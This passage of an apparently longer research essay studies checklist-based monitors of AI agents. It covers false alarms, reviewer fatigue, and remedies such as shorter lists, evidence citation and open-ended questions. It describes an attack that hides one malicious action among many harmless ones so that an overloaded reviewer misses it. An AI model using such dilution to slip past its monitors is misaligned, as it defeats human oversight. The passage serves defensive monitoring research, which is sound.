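With a capacity of 25 reviews, the simulated reviewer loses two percentage points with each further review, reaching the floor of 20% at the 65th. Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

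By the same formula, a long checklist could make the monitor more complete but the company less safe. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 25 reads flags in random order. The monitor from the first example raises 65 flags, 16 of them real, and the reviewer recognises about 12 of the 16. If the 50 questions gave a monitor perfect recall, so that it flagged all 20 problem trajectories along with 387 harmless ones, the reviewer would recognise about 6 of the 20.

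An attacker could exploit this decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review. Against a guard that sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added roughly 100 harmless actions.

These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than measure it. Turan chose the shape of the decline instead of fitting it to data from real reviewers, and the conclusion that too much escalation lowers safety follows from that choice. A company could also hire more reviewers or have them read the most severe flags first. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and a company can easily check it by slipping known problems into the queue and recording how many its reviewers catch late in a shift.

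### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a shorter list of critical items, as in aviation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* measured how much lists used to score a model's answers for training can be shortened. Keeping the most informative criteria made it possible to drop about 20% of the list, compared with only 9% when cutting at random, and still get scores that correlated at 0.95 with those from the full list.

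Cutting a checklist from 50 questions to 40 lowers the false alarm rate only from 39% to 33%, and reaching 5% would mean keeping just five questions. It makes more sense to shorten the wording first, since Apollo Research found that terse versions lost little. If questions must still be removed, those that cause many false alarms are better candidates than those that seldom find anything, which may concern rare disasters.

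Putting critical questions first may matter less for models than for pilots. In the 2025 test with 500 words, models followed instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones, but when Vasileva shuffled the rules for newer models, position had almost no effect.

Selecting questions by context can reduce false alarms further. If a fixed rule activates the deletion questions only when the agent deletes something, a typical trajectory might need 10 of the 50 questions, and the false alarm rate would fall to about 10%. That figure assumes that irrelevant questions cause as many mistaken flags as relevant ones, but they may cause fewer, because a monitor is unlikely to flag an email that the agent never sent. The rule can also fail when an agent destroys data without using a delete command.

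Another option is to split the list into separate calls. Results from newer judges suggest grouping up to about ten questions per call rather than making one call for each. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a call for every criterion cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole list together, but their texts were short. A monitor would reread the entire trajectory on each call, so five groups of ten would use nearly five times as much input as one call with all fifty questions.

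Checking facts in separate calls can also reduce false alarms but miss more omissions. Fox and colleagues detected the most omissions with a method that listed and checked the facts in a single call. It detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and had a false alarm rate of 6.2%. A pipeline that checked each fact separately lowered the false alarm rate to 2.7%, and every flag named the missing fact, but it detected only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and cost about ten times as much. The pipeline may be the better choice where reviewers' time is scarcer than computing power.

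A company can also require evidence for every answer, including "not applicable". In *Gavel* (2026), an agent fills in a checklist about a legal case and may mark an item "not applicable" only if it cites text that rules the item out. For example, a court's final dismissal of a case can show that there was no settlement. A company could similarly require a monitor to cite the approval message for each folder, or to report that a search of the tool calls found no deletion.

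Software can check that a cited message exists and came before the deletion, which makes it harder for the monitor to answer "yes" without evidence. This check does less to prevent false alarms, as Yang and colleagues' test of quoted evidence showed, though requiring the monitor to find the evidence before it answers may help. Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count for human explanations, but a language model can easily meet one with padding.

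The remedy for anchoring is to ask an open-ended question, which let Asgari and colleagues' judges catch the unforeseen problems that the six fixed checks had missed. The researchers didn't test whether this question should come before the list. Siddique recommends a similar order for engineers, who would think for themselves before reading a model's hazard analysis.

Asking a language model an open question about what could have harmed anyone before the listed questions may not help much if both are in the same prompt, because the model reads the whole list before it starts to answer. It would be cleaner to ask the open question in a separate call that includes the trajectory, the request and the rules but no hazard list, and to ask the listed questions in later calls. For the 100-step trajectory in the earlier estimate, one such call on the finished record would add about 2% to the agent's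 own input. A test could ask the open question before the list, after it and without it, on trajectories with faults that the list omits, and compare how many of those faults the monitor finds at the same false alarm rate.
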